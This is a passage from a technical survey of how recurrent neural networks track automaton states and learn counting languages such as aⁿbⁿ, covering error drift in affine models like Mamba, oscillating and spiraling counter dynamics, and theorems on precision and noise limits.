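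Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analyzed this trade-off in 1994. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty to the product of the Jacobians of successive steps. To store a bit reliably, a network has to contract around its attractors, which makes the product shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Recent inputs therefore dominate the gradient, and the network learns little from earlier ones. The gradient lasts longer if the state passes close to the boundary between two attractors, where the slope can exceed 1, but a small error there can flip the bit.

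A memory with a slope of exactly 1, such as an LSTM cell whose forget gate is fully open, passes the gradient back unchanged and also carries every error forward unchanged.

### Length failure in modern recurrent models

Many recent recurrent language models, including Mamba, update their state with an affine map. For a given input, the next state is a matrix times the old state plus a vector, with no sigmoid. This lets a computer process all positions of a text in parallel. But Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that such a model cannot both hold automaton states exactly and correct errors that push it from one state toward another.

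If a one-dimensional map ax + b leaves two different values unchanged, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, so the map leaves every error unchanged too. In more dimensions, the same holds along the directions that separate the automaton states, for any input string that returns each state to itself. Small inaccuracies in the learned weights then add up as the string repeats, so one that moves the state by 0.001 in the same direction each time moves it by 1 after 1,000 repetitions.

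Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, addition modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as the input rearranged them. The table gives the longest tested length at which the best one-layer model of each type was at least 90 percent accurate. A dash means the model never learned the training lengths. All models except the last are affine.

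| Model | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – | – | – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 | 100 | – |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Simple recurrent network (tanh) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Parity is an easy case for affine models. The map for 1 can swap the two states by reflection. This reverses an error each time without removing it, so the error need not build up. For the three-object task, Chung and colleagues measured the spread of states for the same order, relative to the distance between states for different orders. The number of steps before this ratio reached one half predicted how long a model would stay accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales.

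The theorem does not establish how soon an affine model will fail. One two-layer model reached 1,000 on the three-object task. Replacing tanh with ReLU or several other nonlinear functions also gave 1,000, but normalizing the size of the state alone did not help.

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, traced drift in one type of affine model to a single term, the vector added to the state at each step. The model first reflects its state in directions that depend on the input, then adds this vector, which also depends on the input. Howe trained it on sequences of 32 symbols to follow one of five objects through repeated rearrangements. At step 512, its median accuracy was 0.20, the same as guessing. An otherwise identical model without the added vector scored 1.00.

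Setting the vector to zero after training, without retraining, restored accurate tracking in 18 of 20 models across four tasks. These models had learned the right automaton, but the added vector was hiding it. Howe suggests that the vector grows because training rewards larger outputs and because reflections alone cannot enlarge the state.

Reflections preserve distances, so they do not correct errors either. The models still drifted without the vector when counting modulo 3. Two reflections make a rotation. If each rotation should be 120 degrees but is off by 0.12 degrees, the error reaches 60 degrees after 500 steps, halfway to the next count. Howe leaves open why the other tasks did not drift in this way.

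Language models trained on ordinary text can also fail because they reach states that did not arise in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied Mamba models trained on 2,048-token texts, whose predictions got worse beyond that length. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. They argue that the model never learns to use the states that arise later, because training always starts from a zero state and stops after a short text.

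To test this, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained existing models a little further, starting each text from the model's final state on a different text. After 500 training steps, about 0.1 percent of the original training, the models' predictions remained good on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Random starting states worked less well. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they failed even when their mean and variance matched those of real states.

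This extra training does not guarantee exact memory. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also trained a small Mamba-2 model to copy sequences of 50 to 100 characters, and their method raised its accuracy on sequences of 300 from 27 to 47 percent. Unfamiliar states also do not explain every failure. Howe started training from an exact solution, and the training made the model fail on long sequences. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) examines the eigenvalues of Mamba's state-transition matrix as a possible cause, relating them to how the state converges as the text grows.

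Some transformers also apply one learned map repeatedly. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) describes one that runs the same block once for each swap in a list. This model and an ordinary seven-layer transformer trained with a similar amount of computation were both perfectly accurate on new lists of the lengths they had been trained on. The model with the repeated block stayed accurate on longer lists than the ordinary transformer did, but both did about as well as guessing on lists of 40 to 80 swaps.

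Simple recurrent networks now do better on the Tomita languages than Zeng and colleagues' results might suggest. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained several models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A simple recurrent network and an LSTM both scored 100 percent on languages 3 to 7. Gated DeltaNet, an affine model, scored 75 percent on language 5 and 55 percent on language 6. But the simple recurrent network averaged 82 percent on a task whose answer depended only on the first symbol.

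Pert and colleagues' own model combines neighboring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so it applies its learned map to a string of 500 symbols in nine rounds instead of 500 steps. It scored 100 percent on 18 of their 21 tasks. On the other three, which involved deeply nested brackets, it scored between 96 and 98.5 percent, and training on longer strings raised these scores to at least 99.9 percent.

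## Counting by spiraling in and out

Slow movement near a saddle point ruined the automaton states in Tino and colleagues' network, but it can also be useful. Recognizing the language aⁿbⁿ requires infinitely many functional states, more than any finite set of attractors can provide. A network can instead store the count as the distance of its state from a fixed point, as Pollack's hand-built parenthesis recognizer does. In 1995, researchers found that networks could learn a version of this method through training.

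### Twenty networks learn aⁿbⁿ

Wiles and Elman trained 20 simple recurrent networks, each with two recurrent units, to predict the next symbol in a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings. The training set had 356 strings with n from 1 to 11. Short strings were much more common than long ones, with 129 copies of ab and only seven strings with n = 11. They used backpropagation through time, carrying errors back eight steps.

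The researchers tested the networks on n from 1 to 30 at three points in training. After one million input symbols, nine networks predicted correctly up to n = 7 and one up to n = 11. The others had only learned to predict that the current symbol would repeat. After two million, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. After three million, none got past n = 11. The networks that had generalized lost their solutions, and many went back to predicting that the current symbol would repeat. Further groups of 20 networks gave similar results.

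Wiles and Elman looked more closely at a network that reached about n = 18, although they give 21 in their discussion section. They extended its range to n = 85 by slightly adjusting its recurrent weights by hand.

Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected at least one to act as a counter, with an activation that rose or fell steadily as a's arrived. During the a's, one unit swung back and forth in smaller and smaller steps while the other stayed nearly still. At the first b, the units exchanged roles, and the second one swung in growing steps until the string was due to end. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

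They also wrote that the network's state does not reveal the exact count during the a's. The count may not be obvious from a glance at the activations, but the state has to determine it, because the later predictions depend only on the state. Anyone who knows the fixed point and the rate of approach can work out the count from the state's distance to the fixed point.

### An attracting point for a and a saddle point for b

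Wiles and colleagues published the fixed points and eigenvalues of a two-unit network that counts in this way:

| Input map | Fixed point | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.44, 0.03) | −0.775 and −0.395 |
| b | (0.05, 0.41) | −1.36 and −0.349 |

The fixed point for a attracts in both directions. Displacement along one direction dies out quickly. Along the other, each a multiplies the displacement by −0.775, so it shrinks more slowly and can hold the count. The first b moves the state close to the fixed point for b, a saddle point, where each b multiplies the displacement along the repelling direction by −1.36. The output weights define a straight line across the state space, and the network predicts b on one side and a on the other. The last b of each string should carry the state across this line.

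The technical report *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) gives two conditions for this kind of counting to work. First, the contraction rate under *a* and the expansion rate under *b* should be reciprocals, so that *n* steps out undo *n* steps in.

The second condition is that the attracting point for a should lie on the line along which the saddle point attracts. After many a's, the state is almost at the attracting point. If that point is slightly off the line, the b's magnify the offset along with the count. For example, if the displacement starts at 0.4 and is multiplied by 0.775 with each a, it falls below 0.001 at the 24th a. An offset of 0.001 would then be larger than the displacement that stores the count.

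Because the network reads the strings as a continuous stream, its state after the last b must also be a suitable starting point for the next run of a's.

### How closely the rates must match

In the network of Wiles and colleagues, the rates nearly cancel because their product, 0.775 × 1.36, is 1.054. In the linear approximation, the final displacement is therefore proportional to 1.054ⁿ. It grows about 1.5-fold by n = 8 and about 2.6-fold by n = 18, whereas perfectly matched rates would keep it the same for every n.

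A network can tolerate some mismatch because the line only has to separate the state after the last b from the states before it. To see how much, suppose that every string starts with a displacement of 0.4, and that the first b carries this displacement to the saddle point and, like every other b, multiplies it by −1.36. The linear approximation then gives the following values.

| n | After the a's | Two b's before the end | After the last b |
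|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.310 | – | 0.422 |
| 3 | −0.186 | 0.253 | 0.468 |
| 8 | 0.052 | 0.329 | 0.609 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 0.407 | 0.752 |
| 13 | −0.015 | 0.428 | 0.793 |

The displacement changes sign at every step. After n a's and n b's it has changed sign an even number of times, so it always ends on the positive side. One b earlier it is on the negative side, far from the line. The state most easily confused with the final one is therefore two b's before the end, where the displacement is smaller by a factor of 1.36², or 1.85. A line at 0.415 works for every n up to 12. At n = 13, the state crosses it two symbols too early.

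*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* compares four trained networks. The table lists the rates it gives, along with their products.

| Network | Correct up to n | Rate under a | Rate under b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |
| Oscillating | 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| Monotonic | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| Monotonic | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |

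The calculation above gives upper limits of about 40 and 24 consecutive lengths for the two oscillating networks. The network with the higher limit also has the longer actual range, but both ranges, 25 and 16, are shorter than the limits, as one would expect if the line is not ideally placed and the alignment is imperfect. Rodriguez and Elman (1999) accordingly describe the simple recurrent network as a limited counter in *Watching the Transients*.

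### Monotonic counters

In a monotonic solution, the rates are positive and the state moves steadily in one direction during the a's and in another during the b's. This is closer to what Wiles and Elman had expected, but monotonic networks trained by gradient descent usually generalized less well.

One reason is that in a monotonic network, the state one b before the end is on the same side of the fixed point as the final state. With rates of 0.775 and 1.36, the line has to separate displacements that differ by a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.85, so a single line works for only six consecutive lengths instead of 12. To count equally far, a monotonic network would need the product of its two rates to be about twice as close to 1.

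The monotonic network that reached n = 8 had a second problem. Its map for b had no repelling fixed point near the state's path, only a slow point. A state can stay near a repelling fixed point as long as required if it starts close enough, but it always passes a slow point within some maximum number of steps. Such a network can't count beyond that number, however precise its arithmetic. At n = 9, this network crossed the line on the eighth b.

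### Why gradient descent loses the counter

In exact arithmetic, rates of −1/2 and −2 would match as well as any others. But halving a displacement of 0.4 takes it below 0.001 at the ninth a, so an alignment error of 0.001 would limit the count much sooner than with a rate of −0.775. Noise and rounding errors have the same effect. A network with imperfect weights therefore does better with rates closer to −1, which requires weights close to the flip bifurcation at −1. A counter needs to stay on one side of that boundary for a and on the other side for b, whereas Pollack's parity network only had to cross it once.

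In a simple recurrent network, the symbol can make this switch only by shifting the biases. Take a logistic unit with self-weight −6. With a bias of −0.83, its fixed point is at 0.15, where the slope is −0.77, so oscillations around it shrink. With a bias of 1.48, the fixed point moves to 0.35, where the slope is −1.37, so small oscillations grow. The boundary is at a bias of about −0.05.

In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues mapped this boundary for a single unit by varying its self-weight and bias and counting how many steps it took to settle from a starting value of 0.5. Only combinations in a narrow ridge close to the boundary gave long oscillations. In the trained networks, the unit active during the a's generally lay just outside the ridge, and the unit active during the b's lay just inside it.

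They saved about 200 successful sets of weights, and every network oscillated. The weights fell into eight versions of one solution, which differed in which unit counted the a's and in whether each unit's activations were inverted. With the best training settings, 60 percent of networks reached n = 12 at some point, compared with about 20 percent on average. Training worked best when it traced errors back over about as many steps as the largest n in the training set.

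Training usually had three phases. The weights first moved smoothly towards the ridge, and the updates became irregular near it. Then a large simultaneous change in a bias and an input weight moved the network out of the region where it could count. Bodén and colleagues calculated the error gradient around one successful solution and found that it changed abruptly in both size and direction near the boundary. This may be because the effects of a weight change build up over many steps when an eigenvalue is close to −1, as Hazelden and Shea-Brown's analysis of learning near a flip suggests.

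Crossing the boundary completely changes the network's predictions on long strings. If the rate under b falls below 1 in size, the saddle point becomes an attractor. Further b's then bring the state closer to it instead of pushing it across the line, and the network can predict b forever. This fits the many networks in Wiles and Elman's experiment that went back to repeating the current symbol.

The two units also have to stay coordinated. Small changes in the weight from the first unit to the second greatly altered the size of the oscillations during the b's. Across the successful networks, this weight was correlated with the weight from the a input to the first unit and, with the opposite sign, with the weight from the second unit back to the first. When Bodén and colleagues adjusted all three weights together by hand in a test network, learning became much more stable.

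*Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, by Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, describes an experiment that shows how strongly the weights depend on each other. They copied some weights from a successful network, kept them fixed, and trained the rest from random values. They counted a network as successful if, at any point in training, it was correct for every n up to 12.

| Weights copied and kept fixed | Networks that succeeded |
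|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Output weights | 52% |
| Output weights and self-weights | 96% |
| Output weights and weights between the two units | 0% |
| All recurrent weights | 0% |

Copying correct values can therefore make the task easier or prevent the network from learning it at all. The failures probably occurred because the remaining weights had to match the fixed ones exactly, whereas in ordinary training both can adjust. Even the most reliable method, fixing the output weights and self-weights, did not produce stable networks. Tonkes and colleagues tested each network after every one of 10,000 training strings, and no network trained this way passed more than 23 of these tests.

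### Hill-climbing to longer strings

Tonkes and colleagues also tried a method that does not use gradients. It adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the new network if it has a larger N, where N is the largest number for which the network is correct on every string from n = 1 to N. If N is unchanged, the method keeps the new network only if it makes a smaller error on the next string.

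Under this rule, a network can't lose a solution it has found. In 50 runs of 100,000 steps each, 18 networks reached n = 12 or more, and the best network in the study reached n = 53. Wiles and colleagues report a jump from n = 42 to n = 49 in a single update.

These figures are not directly comparable with the n = 18 that gradient descent reached after training on strings up to n = 11. Hill-climbing keeps testing networks on longer strings, so a network that reaches n = 49 has already been selected on strings nearly that long, and only the jumps show generalization. In the jump to n = 49, the method had compared errors on strings up to n = 43, but the new network was also correct for n = 44 to 49.

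The linear approximation explains why such jumps become larger as the network improves. With an expansion rate of 1.36, the network can handle 42 consecutive lengths if the product is 1.015 and 49 if it is 1.0128, so a change of 0.2 percent adds seven lengths. By the same calculation, counting to 85 would require a product within about 0.7 percent of 1.

Of the 18 networks that hill-climbing trained successfully, 11 had two positive self-weights, and all such networks were monotonic. Only six had two negative self-weights, which produced oscillation. One monotonic network jumped from n = 33 to n = 45 in a single update, so monotonic solutions can count quite far if training matches their rates closely enough.

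Hill-climbing also found a third kind of solution, in which one unit counted both the a's and the b's while the other switched it between the two modes. *Artificial Evolution of Syntactic Aptitude* reports another way to count, found by evolving populations of simple recurrent networks and selecting those that best learned context-free grammars. After some generations, some networks represented nesting depth by the activation values of the units feeding their recurrent connections.

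### Spirals in second-order networks

The separate matrices of a second-order network allow another way of counting. Bodén and Blair (2003), in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*, trained 1,200 second-order networks with two state units on aⁿbⁿ. About 150 learned the language up to n = 10. Of these, about 80 percent oscillated, 5 percent were monotonic, and 15 percent used what Bodén and Blair call an entangled spiral.

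In an entangled spiral, the fixed points for a and b are almost in the same place. Each a rotates the state around the fixed point and moves it slightly inward. Each b rotates the state by the same angle in the opposite direction and moves it outward. Both maps have complex eigenvalues, which averaged 0.48 ± 0.83i for a and 0.61 ± 1.08i for b and correspond to rotations of about 60 degrees per symbol.

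Oscillation can be seen as a special case of spiraling in which each step rotates the state by half a turn. For any fixed angle of rotation per step, n steps back undo the rotation of n steps forward, so the state ends in the same direction for every n.

A simple recurrent network with two units can't form this kind of spiral. The direction of rotation depends on the signs of the weights between the two units, and these weights are the same for both symbols. The slopes of the logistic function are always positive, so they can change the amount of rotation but not its direction.

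The table compares the two solutions. Bodén and Blair measured generalization after training the successful networks a little longer and recorded the best result for each.

| | Oscillation | Entangled spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate under a (size) | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Average rate under b (size) | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Average largest n | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Best network | 29 | 19 |

The spiral's average rates may explain why it does worse on long strings. Two a's and eight a's differ by a full turn, so they leave the state in nearly the same direction from the fixed point. Only the distance from that point separates them, and at a rate of 0.97 per symbol, it shrinks by just 17 percent over six symbols. The product of the spiral's average rates is also 1.23, far from the 0.96 that Bodén and Blair measured for oscillation. The linear approximation alone can't explain how spirals count as far as they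 do, because the maps are no longer linear far from the fixed points. The outward spiral under b slows down as it approaches a closed curve around the fixed point.

In balanced parentheses, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, the network has to switch repeatedly between counting up and counting down. In an oscillating network, the fixed point for b must therefore also lie on the line along which the a map contracts fastest, so that the count can pass back from b to a as well. The oscillating network that reached n = 16 in the 1995 technical report predicted the end of strings such as aabaabbb without training on them. A spiraling network doesn't need this transfer, because its states for aa and aaaabb are almost the same.

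Bodén and Blair took 20 oscillating and 20 spiraling networks that had learned aⁿbⁿ and trained them further on balanced parentheses. Six oscillating networks and five spiraling ones passed a first test of 20 strings. In a second test on 100 new strings, ten oscillating networks averaged 78 correct and ten spiraling networks averaged 52, even though spiraling seems better suited to the task. None of the 300 networks that started from small random weights learned balanced parentheses.

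### Counting down and up at once

A recurrent network can handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which defeats a machine with a single stack, by building a second count while it uses up the first. Wiles and colleagues give the eigenvalues of a second-order network with two state units that learned to do so:

| Input map | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.725 (up) | – |
| b | −1.42 (down) | −0.762 (up) |
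| c | – | −1.34 (down) |

The b map has a saddle point. The state moves away from it along one eigenvector, which counts down the a's and shows when the first c is due. The state also moves towards the saddle along the other eigenvector, which stores the number of b's for the c map to count down. In aⁿbⁿ, this attracting direction only brings the state into position. The products of the rates are 1.03 for the first count and 1.02 for the second. Bodén and Wiles (2002), in *On learning context-free and context-sensitive languages*, call these dynamics qualitatively different from those of LSTM networks, which also learned a context-sensitive language.

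Gradient descent worked for second-order networks on this task, but researchers did not get it to work for simple recurrent networks. Chalup and Blair (2003) used hill-climbing instead in *Incremental training of first order recurrent neural networks*. Their networks had three recurrent units and extra connections straight from input to output. They rearranged the training strings from time to time, because a network that reads a continuous stream can otherwise come to rely on one order.

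Chalup and Blair trained 40 networks twice from the same initial weights, once starting with strings up to n = 3 and moving on to longer ones, and once starting with strings up to n = 8. Gradual training succeeded in 23 of 40 runs and direct training in 10. Of the 23 networks that succeeded with gradual training, 17 had only positive self-weights and tended to be monotonic, while 9 of the 10 that succeeded with direct training had at least one negative self-weight and tended to oscillate.

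The directly trained networks were more likely to generalize from n = 8 to n = 9. Six of the ten successful direct runs produced a network that did so for at least one ordering of the strings, compared with about seven of the 23 gradual runs. No network handled every ordering at n = 9, and none handled strings much longer than those in training. These results again favor oscillation, but the two groups were also trained differently, and ten runs is a small sample.

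The networks also gained and lost the ability to generalize during training, although the signs of the self-weights and the general pattern of movement hardly changed. Chalup and Blair concluded that bifurcations were not the cause. This does not contradict Bodén and colleagues' findings about gradient descent, because a counter can lose range without crossing a bifurcation. In the linear approximation for aⁿbⁿ, changing the product from 1.01 to 1.02 halves the number of lengths that one line can handle.

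### Keeping one count while making another

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles used a limited palindrome language whose strings have the form aⁿbᵐBᵐAⁿ, such as aabBAA. The network has to count the a's, keep that number while it counts up the b's and back down the B's, and then use it to predict where the A's end.

Before training any networks, they designed a solution with five state variables. Four count the four symbols, and the fifth copies the number of a's and holds it until the first A arrives. They then trained simple recurrent networks with five recurrent units on 68 strings, each with at most 12 symbols in its first half. About half the networks learned to predict some transitions between symbols, but none learned the whole training set.

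The best network made one error on each of 28 training strings. On strings with two or four a's, it failed to predict the change from B to A. On strings with one a and more than two b's, it predicted the end of the string too early. Yet it was correct on many strings longer than any in training. One of these was a⁹b⁹B⁹A⁹, even though the training strings with nine a's had at most three b's.

For the b's, the network used the familiar combination of an attracting point and a saddle point, mainly in its third and fourth units. It stored the number of a's as a slight displacement of the whole path through the b's and B's, whereas the hand-designed solution stores it in a separate unit. The state after the last B therefore fell into a different small cluster for each number of a's. These clusters lay on a path towards a fixed point, and the A map expanded the differences between them again. After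 five a's and two A's, the states with and without b's in between differed by less than 0.08 in total across the five units.

The same arrangement caused the errors. The small displacement that stored the number of a's changed sides as that number grew, and with two or four a's it left the state on the wrong side of the line between predicting B and predicting A. Oscillation gives a single count more room for error, but here the oscillation of one count interfered with reading the other. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (Rodríguez, 2001) extended the analysis to more languages. In one case the network had something like an explicit store, and in others it kept earlier counts in slight displacements of its path.

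To recognize full palindromes, a network must track much more than a few counts. In the limited language, every a comes before every b and there is at least one a, so a first half of 12 symbols can take only 12 forms. If a's and b's can come in any order, it can take 4,096, and each additional symbol doubles the number of histories the network must distinguish. Tabor (2003), in *Learning Exponential State-Growth Languages by Hill Climbing*, notes that recurrent networks had done poorly on languages whose number of states grows this quickly. In that paper, a new architecture trained by hill climbing learned several of them almost perfectly.

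## What noise and limited precision allow

A spiraling counter stores larger numbers as smaller distances from a fixed point, so its range depends on how precisely the network can hold its state. Precision and noise also affect what recurrent networks in general can compute. A simple recurrent network can provably compute anything a computer can if its state has unlimited precision and it can run for any length of time after the input ends. With a little noise at every step, it can provably do no more than a finite automaton.

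### A stack in the digits of a number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved the first theorem for units that clip a weighted sum z to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped value, σ(z), is 0 when z is below 0, 1 when z is above 1, and z otherwise.

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite control unit and an unlimited tape. Cutting the tape at the machine's current position gives two stacks, and Siegelmann and Sontag stored each stack in the activation of one unit. The activation is a fraction in base 4 with the top symbol as its first digit. The digit 1 represents a stored 0, the digit 3 represents a stored 1, and an empty stack has the value 0. If the value is q, the operations are:

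- push 0: q/4 + 1/4
- push 1: q/4 + 3/4
- read the top symbol: σ(4q − 2)
- pop the top symbol s: 4q − 2s − 1

For example:

| Operation | Value of q | In base 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start empty | 0 | 0 |
| Push 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Push 0 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Push 1 | 0.859375 | 0.313 |
| Pop 1 | 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| Pop 0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Pop 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the top of the stack at 0.859375 gives σ(1.4375) = 1, and at 0.4375 it gives σ(−0.25) = 0.

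The unused digits leave a gap between the two cases. The value lies between 1/4 and 1/2 when the top symbol is 0, and between 3/4 and 1 when it is 1. In ordinary binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close together although their first digits differ, so a continuous unit could not read the top symbol reliably.

The network also has to decide when to pop, which seems to require multiplying the stack by a control signal. Pollack had earlier described a Turing-equivalent network with such multiplications and conjectured that they were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided them by using clipping as a switch. Let c be 1 when the network should pop and 0 when it should leave the stack alone. Then the update is

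q′ = σ( σ(4q − 2s + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

When c is 1, the first inner term is the popped value and the second is 0. When c is 0, the first term is negative, so clipping sets it to 0, and the second is q. A network of 1,058 such units can simulate a universal Turing machine with only a constant slowdown.

### How many digits the stack needs

Each push adds two binary digits to the stored number. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimate that 32-bit arithmetic has room for roughly 15 stored zeros. The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits, so it has room for only twelve, and pushing a thirteenth leaves the number unchanged. The 64-bit format has room for 27.

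In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a computation of T steps needs a number of digits at most proportional to T. Each step can multiply an error by at most some constant, so the initial error has to be exponentially small. Each pop multiplies errors by 4, so an error of 0.001 grows to 0.256 after four pops, more than the gap of 0.25 between the two ranges. Siegelmann and Sontag describe their networks as somewhat robust to noise because small enough errors do not affect the result. For this stack, however, the tolerable error shrinks as the computation gets longer, so no fixed amount of noise is small enough for all lengths.

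A network's computational power also depends on the type of weights it uses. Siegelmann (1996) explains in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* that clipped units with whole-number weights can only form a finite automaton, since every activation is 0 or 1. Rational weights give the network the power of a Turing machine. Arbitrary real weights make it more powerful still, because the digits of a single irrational weight can contain an infinite table of answers, much as the starting state does in Moore's chaotic recognizers.

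### What a little noise takes away

Casey stated as a corollary that a network can perform only finite-state computations if noise can move its state by up to a fixed distance and it must still always give the right answer. Maass and Orponen's *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998) extended the result to networks that are sometimes wrong. An earlier version of that paper pointed out two errors in Casey's proof. Casey assumed that a closed, bounded region can contain only finitely many separate sets with nonempty interiors, but the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. He also relied on an argument that assumed from the start that the language was regular. Casey's 1998 correction restates the underlying theorem more generally and gives a new proof of the corollary.

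The corollary is easy to see if every error up to the maximum size can occur. Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and noise can then shift it by anything up to 0.05 in either direction. After any string, the possible states include an interval at least 0.1 wide. If two strings require different answers after the same continuation, their possible states cannot overlap, because a state in the overlap would sometimes lead to a wrong answer. The range from −0.05 to 1.05 has room for at most 11 such intervals, so the network has at most 11 functional states.

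This argument fails for Gaussian noise, which can carry any state anywhere, so that no network is perfectly reliable. Maass and Orponen's theorem covers that case under four assumptions:

1. The state stays within a bounded region. The input maps need not be continuous.
2. Noise acts at every step. It moves state p to a random state q with probability density z(p, q), which may depend on p and may link the errors of different units.
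3. The density does not vary too abruptly. The region divides into finitely many pieces, and for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that z(p, q) and z(p, q′) differ by at most ε whenever q and q′ are in the same piece and no more than δ apart. The same δ works for every p.
4. For some fixed ρ > 0, the network accepts every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ.

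Under these assumptions, the language is regular however weak the noise is, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the network can keep computing for any length of time after the input ends. The second assumption excludes faults that occur only occasionally and otherwise leave a continuous state unchanged.

The proof replaces the network's state with the probability distribution over its possible states. Noise smooths this distribution at every step, so the same limit on how abruptly a distribution can vary applies to all of them. The proof then divides the region into small cells and rounds the probability density in each. Only finitely many rounded distributions are possible, so the strings fall into finitely many groups, and strings in the same group have nearly identical distributions. Reading the same further symbols cannot increase the total difference between two distributions,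 so if that difference starts small enough, the acceptance probabilities cannot fall on opposite sides of the gap between 1/2 − ρ and 1/2 + ρ. Each group is therefore contained in one functional state, and a language with finitely many functional states is regular.

Noise that causes large errors can do less harm than noise that causes small ones if it preserves more information about the original state. Maass and Orponen point out that noise which moves an activation x to within ε of −x seems less harmful than noise which moves x anywhere within 10ε of its original value, even though the first kind can cause a larger error.

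They also proved a converse. For every regular language, some recurrent network recognizes it without error as long as no component of the noise exceeds a certain size. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks subject to it cannot recognize many regular languages either. To compute parity, for example, a network has to store one bit. If noise flips that bit with probability 0.001 at each step, the network is right only about 57 percent of the time after 1,000 steps, and its accuracy keeps falling towards one half. When noise can carry every state into a common region, each step brings the state distributions for different input histories closer together, as a contraction does with the states themselves.

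### Competence and performance

Wiles and colleagues accept that no network can process a non-regular language robustly, but they question how much this matters. A computer with four gigabytes of memory is strictly a finite automaton with 2 to the power 2³⁵ states, but people describe it as a Turing machine with limited memory because that explains its behavior better. Linguists likewise credit people with competence for nested sentences, although their performance breaks down when the nesting gets deep. Wiles and colleagues propose treating counting networks the same way. An automaton that accepts aⁿbⁿ up to n = 49 needs 100 states, none of which would help with n = 50, while the dynamical description needs only four eigenvectors.

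They expect noise to cause gradual degradation, whereas a computer fails abruptly when it runs out of memory. A linear model of the counter lets us check this. Suppose the displacement starts at 0.4, each a multiplies it by −0.775, and each b divides it by −0.775. The decision line is at 0.32, halfway between the final displacement and the one two b's earlier, and every step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

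| n | Chance that the state misses the line at the last b |
|---|---|
| 5 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 15 | 19% |
| 20 | 40% |

The decline is gradual, as they predicted, but it spans only a few lengths. Making the noise ten times weaker adds only about nine lengths, because each additional pair of symbols multiplies the accumulated noise by about 1.29.

The analogy is weaker for the networks that training produced. It implies that a network with perfect arithmetic would recognize aⁿbⁿ at every length, but only a network with exactly matched rates has this competence. The hand-built networks that Wiles and colleagues mention meet that condition, while the trained two-unit network, with rates of −0.775 and −1.36, does not. Under the linear approximation, even without noise, that network would predict the end of the string after 84 b's when given 100 a's. Its idealized language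 would still be non-regular, with about 0.83 b's for every a, but it would not be aⁿbⁿ. The argument made by Wiles and colleagues does explain why networks generalize beyond the training lengths, which a list of automaton states cannot explain.

### What survives when the weights become infinite

Another way to exclude solutions that depend on fine precision is to make every unit behave like a switch. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, multiplies all of a network's weights and biases by a number N and lets N go to infinity, which gives a saturated network. The logistic function then jumps from 0 to 1, and tanh jumps from −1 to 1. The network accepts a language if, as N grows, its output approaches 1 for each string in the language and 0 for every other string. It reads one symbol per step and takes no extra steps after the last symbol.

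A saturated simple recurrent network with k tanh units has at most 2ᵏ states, since each unit is −1 or 1. Merrill proved that such networks recognize exactly the regular languages. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves the same for simple recurrent networks with finite precision.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, updates each state value h by

h′ = zh + (1 − z)u

where the gate z lies between 0 and 1, and the new value u comes from a tanh. After saturation, z is 0 or 1, so the unit either keeps its old value or replaces it with −1 or 1. GRUs therefore also recognize only the regular languages.

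An LSTM updates its memory cell c by

c′ = fc + iv

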